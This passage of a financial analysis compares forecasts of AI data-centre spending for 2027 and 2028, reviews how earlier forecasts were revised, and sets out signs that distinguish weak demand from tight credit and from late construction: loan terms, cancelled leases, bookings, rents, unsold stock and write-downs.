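| Forecaster, 2026 | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, June | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion (+45%), at most $1.4 trillion (+89%) | – |
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | $841 billion (+25%) | $892 billion (+6%) |
| Goldman Sachs, September | Five US hyperscalers | $1.2 trillion (over +50%) | – |
| TrendForce, October | Nine US and Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | – |
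| SemiAnalysis, November | Accelerators only | – | $758 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, December | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.34 trillion (+56%) | $2.01 trillion (+50%) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | about +40% | about +7% to 9% |

### The argument over 2028

The dollar figures cover different companies, but we can compare the growth rates by applying each to the four hyperscalers' $730 billion in 2026. The last column below uses the earlier rough assumption that every machine runs for four years.

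| Growth rates from | Spending in 2027, $ billion | Spending in 2028, $ billion | Machines owned at the end of 2028, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 913 | 967 | 2.0 times |
| Bloomberg Intelligence (8% in 2028) | 1,022 | 1,104 | 2.1 times |
| Goldman Sachs, December | 1,136 | 1,704 | 2.6 times |

Goldman's spending forecast is 11% higher than Bloomberg Intelligence's for 2027 and 54% higher for 2028. But even at UBS's growth rates, the companies would own twice as many machines at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026, or somewhat fewer if purchase prices kept rising. Demand would have to double in those two years to keep rental prices where they are.

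Goldman expects spending on AI data centres to grow by 50% in 2028, but that growth depends on buildings that nobody has started. It expects the industry to add about 35 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 57 in 2028, and considers only about 35 of those 57 fairly safe. At the cost per gigawatt its forecast implies for 2028, building only the safer 35 gigawatts would cost about $1.23 trillion, 8% less than it expects the industry to spend in 2027.

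Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that almost all the conditions that favoured rapid building until mid-2026 had since weakened. Until then, demand was accelerating, developers were signing power and customer contracts early, and investors were keen to lend. His colleague Vasu Kasibhotla expects that difficulties in raising money and finishing buildings will hold neoclouds back until 2030.

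SemiAnalysis put more weight on customers. It cut its forecast mainly because frontier labs' revenue was growing more slowly and projects without a hyperscaler behind them were finding it harder to raise money. A delay to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres was a smaller factor. The cause of a slowdown matters for rents because computing could stay scarce if Bloomberg Intelligence is right that money and buildings are the main limits, whereas slower growth at the labs would leave owners with unused machines.

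SemiAnalysis's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. In November SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of Nvidia's 2027 computing revenue by 22%, while Nvidia's own forecast implies total revenue of about $741 billion in the year to January 2028. If four-fifths of that came from accelerators, Nvidia would sell $593 billion of them in roughly 2027. SemiAnalysis's total for 2028 is only $165 billion higher, and that difference would have to cover every other chip maker's sales and any growth at Nvidia.

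None of these forecasters expects total spending to fall, though Oracle plans to cut its own in the 2029 financial year. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo said around the start of December that growth in the hyperscalers' AI spending might have peaked, which would still allow spending to rise for years.

A surplus could still arrive in 2028 if Goldman's forecasts are right. Eric Sheridan, who leads the bank's technology research, expects AI supply to catch up with demand in the first half of that year, according to 东方财富网's *高盛评Q2财报：“AI投资巨浪”远未结束 2028年才能达到供需平衡！* (2026). A large part of the record 57 gigawatts would open after the shortage ended.

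### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2026 were far too low. TrendForce first estimated spending at a little over $520 billion in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), then raised that estimate by 84% over the following year. The November figure below comes from TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), the February figure from ITWeb's *Top cloud service providers reach combined $710bn capex* (2026) and the May figure from TrendForce (2026).

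| Date of forecast | Companies | Spending in 2026, $ billion | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | over 520 | about 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | over 600 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | over 710 | – |
| May 2026 | 9 | about 830 | 79% |
| October 2026 | 9 | 957 | 106% |

TrendForce added ByteDance to its list during this period, which explains some of the rise in the dollar total but little of the rise in the growth rate.

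Other forecasters also underestimated spending. JPMorgan expected hyperscalers' spending to grow by 30% in 2026, according to Fortune (2025), but the four companies are on course for about 80%. In late 2025 analysts thought growth would slow to 25% by the end of 2026, although Goldman Sachs warned at the time that their estimates had been too low two years running. In January 2026 analysts expected spending to average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, according to Fortune (2026). The four companies will have spent about three-quarters of that $1.5 trillion by the end of 2026.

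Older forecasts were further off. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* reviews the research firm's own forecasts. The firm now expects accelerator sales of $720 billion in 2027, up from an earlier forecast of $125 billion.

Earlier forecasts were too low, but that doesn't show that today's are, even though the consensus for 2027 rose from $920 billion in June to $1.1 trillion in September. Forecasters who assume that next year will be a milder version of this one will be too low throughout a boom and too high when it ends, so a run of low forecasts is little help in predicting when the boom will end. The earlier forecasts were also too low partly because prices rose. Higher component prices account for about a third of the increase Microsoft planned for 2026. Since November, some of the large revisions have been downwards.

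### Loans, cancelled leases and orders

Lenders and landlords make decisions about data centres a year or more before they open, so a slowdown that companies or investors see coming should appear first in loan terms, then in cancelled leases and orders, and then in bookings and company guidance. Rents would fall next, and unsold stock and write-downs would come last. This order wouldn't hold if customers left suddenly, because spot rents can fall within days.

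Loan terms, which show how willing investors are to fund the next round of building, worsened during 2026. Masoni reports Slok's calculation that investors' orders for big technology companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July. In November DIGITIMES (2026), a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that neoclouds were having more trouble getting loans after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in South-East Asia. Some neoclouds could still raise equity. In December the trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest another $3 billion in CoreWeave.

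The ratio of orders to bonds can fall even if investors want as many bonds as before. If they want $100 billion of bonds, the ratio is five when companies offer $20 billion and two when they offer $50 billion. Lenders may also be cautious because export rules could cost data centres their Chinese tenants, even if they have no doubts about demand elsewhere. Tight lending still matters because it can cause a slowdown by itself. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could lead investors to pull out suddenly and turn the boom into a long bust.

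A cancelled lease or order shows that a buyer has changed its plans. According to 杨 (2026), in *高盛：美国数据中心建设热潮有望持续至2028年；集邦咨询：预计2027年存储器产值增速放缓*, TrendForce reported in November that some cloud companies had reduced their memory orders for 2027. TrendForce now expects flash memory, which stores data, to get cheaper in 2027, while DRAM, the working memory in servers, stays scarce. Those companies may need fewer machines, or they may have ordered too much memory during the shortage and no longer see a reason to.

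Many more data centres will probably be cancelled even if demand holds up, because most of the projects requesting large grid connections in the United States will never be built. SemiAnalysis counts more than a terawatt of these requests, about 18 times what Goldman expects the whole world to add in 2028.

### The Microsoft leases of February 2025

On February 21, 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases totalling a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private data-centre operators in the United States. They had heard this from industry contacts. They added that Microsoft was turning fewer preliminary agreements into leases, and suggested that it might have more capacity on the way than it needed.

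The news spread the following Monday, four weeks after the DeepSeek crash. Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas but would keep growing strongly in all regions. It still planned to spend more than $80 billion that financial year. Its shares fell by about 1%, and those of some European makers of electrical equipment fell further.

In March TD Cowen described a much larger retreat over six months, in which Microsoft had abandoned American and European projects that would have used about 2 gigawatts. But Google and Meta had taken over some of the space.

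TD Cowen seems to have been right about the leases, but investors were wrong to take them as evidence of weak demand for AI. Microsoft opened more than 2 gigawatts of data centres in the financial year to June 2025, and the leases in the first report came to about a tenth of that. By the autumn, the company was short of capacity and renting from neoclouds.

OpenAI's move to other suppliers probably explains much of this. In January 2025 Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI took large new projects to Oracle and others. Microsoft then needed fewer sites, although OpenAI's needs were growing fast. A reader who sees a similar report today can check whether another company wants the space. With so little space vacant in the main American markets, another company has usually wanted it.

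### Bookings and company guidance

Bookings measure new demand. Dell, which builds servers, booked $60.9 billion of AI orders in the quarter to July 31, 2026 and delivered $16.4 billion, EconoTimes reports. Its orders were 3.7 times its deliveries. But Microsoft's bookings fell 12% in the September quarter. In a shortage, buyers can inflate bookings by ordering early or twice, and a single contract with an AI lab can distort the comparison for a year.

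A downturn would show in new orders before it showed in backlog. Dell had a backlog of $95 billion, enough to keep delivering at July's pace for more than 17 months without new orders.

The four hyperscalers left their 2026 spending guidance almost unchanged in October and say they will spend more in 2027. Investors learn little from that, because they already expect it. Before the July results, Madeleine Ronner, a fund manager at DWS, said it would be a surprise if the companies did not support further investment. Investors would learn more from a cut, unless it came from cheaper memory or, as at Microsoft in 2026, from an accounting change and construction delays.

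### Rents, unsold stock and write-downs

Rents on long accelerator contracts partly measure expectations, because someone who rents for three years has to guess what computing will cost at the end of that time. Long-contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by an average of 10% in November, though the change may have differed between large and small clusters.

Spot rents measure how scarce accelerators are today. A B200 cost $8.92 an hour to rent in early December on Ornn's index, about 10% less than at its November peak. Spot rents tend to overshoot in both directions, so a fall of that size is weak evidence of a downturn by itself.

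Neither kind of rent reliably moves first. Early in 2026, H100 contract rents rose while SemiAnalysis's composite index barely moved. Ornn's B300 price then peaked in mid-October 2026, before contract rents had their first monthly fall.

A chip maker's inventory rises when buyers stop taking deliveries, but also when the company prepares for new sales, as Alphabet's $13.3 billion of inventory did because of its TPU systems. The inventory figure also excludes chips that are in customers' warehouses waiting for power.

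Gartner said in October that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending was at risk of write-downs (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). Companies take these charges when they admit an asset is worth less than their accounts show. The total is more than twice what the four hyperscalers will have spent from 2023 to 2026, so Gartner must be counting other companies or money that nobody has spent yet. Gartner's figure is a forecast of losses, and the charges companies have reported so far, such as Nvidia's for H200s it couldn't sell in China, are much smaller.

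A large cloud company could own many nearly worthless accelerators and never write them down. Under American accounting rules, it compares the book value of a whole group of assets with the total cash it expects them to bring in, without discounting cash that arrives later. If the expected cash covers the book value, the company records no charge. The absence of write-downs is therefore poor evidence that the accelerators are earning back their cost.

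### Why share prices are a weak sign

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, 2026, the worst trading day in the company's history, just after it reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled. Search revenue was about $1.7 billion below analysts' expectations. The $500 billion drop in market value was roughly 74 times a full year of such shortfalls, so investors were presumably lowering their expectations for search over many years and worrying about negative free cash flow. Neither concern is evidence that customers want fewer accelerators.

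The other results that week were just as hard to interpret. Chittum reports that Amazon's shares fell about 7% because its earnings and revenue missed forecasts, even though demand for its cloud was high. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it beat forecasts and spent less than analysts had predicted.

A slowdown in spending could push hyperscalers' shares up. Alexis Bossard, a fund manager at Edmond de Rothschild, told Reuters that it would be a relief for the hyperscalers and bad news for chip makers. But a fall in chip makers' shares is often a false alarm. By mid-July the main American index of chip shares had fallen nearly 18% from its June peak, yet within weeks Alphabet had raised its spending plan again. Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity noted that the leading shares of the late 1990s fell 20% to 30% several times before the boom ended.

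Share prices can also fall in response to a forecast, and such a fall is not separate evidence that the forecast is right. For example, neocloud shares fell together on December 7 after Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimates, according to 中财网.

### Telling the causes apart

Several signs together are more useful than any one alone. Accelerator rental prices are the most helpful for distinguishing weak demand from the other two causes, but they can also fall when many new machines become available at once, as SemiAnalysis says happened in November.

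| Sign | Weak demand | Tight credit | Late construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan terms | Worsen for everyone as customers' sales disappoint | Worsen first, mainly for neoclouds without strong customers | Worsen for unfinished projects |
| Cancelled leases and orders | Nobody else takes the space or the chips | Richer companies take them over | Buyers leave late sites and sign for others |
| Bookings | Fall at clouds and server makers | Fall at server makers that supply neoclouds, hold up at hyperscalers | Hold up, while backlog grows because deliveries are late |
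| Hyperscalers' guidance | Falls for the following year | Holds or rises | Moves from one year into the next |
| Rents on long contracts | Fall at renewal | Hold or rise | Hold or rise |
| Spot rents | Fall sharply | Hold or rise | Rise |
| Unsold stock | Builds up at chip makers and server builders | Builds up until richer buyers take it | Builds up in customers' warehouses |
| Write-downs | On chips and buildings across the industry | At neoclouds and their lenders | On abandoned sites |
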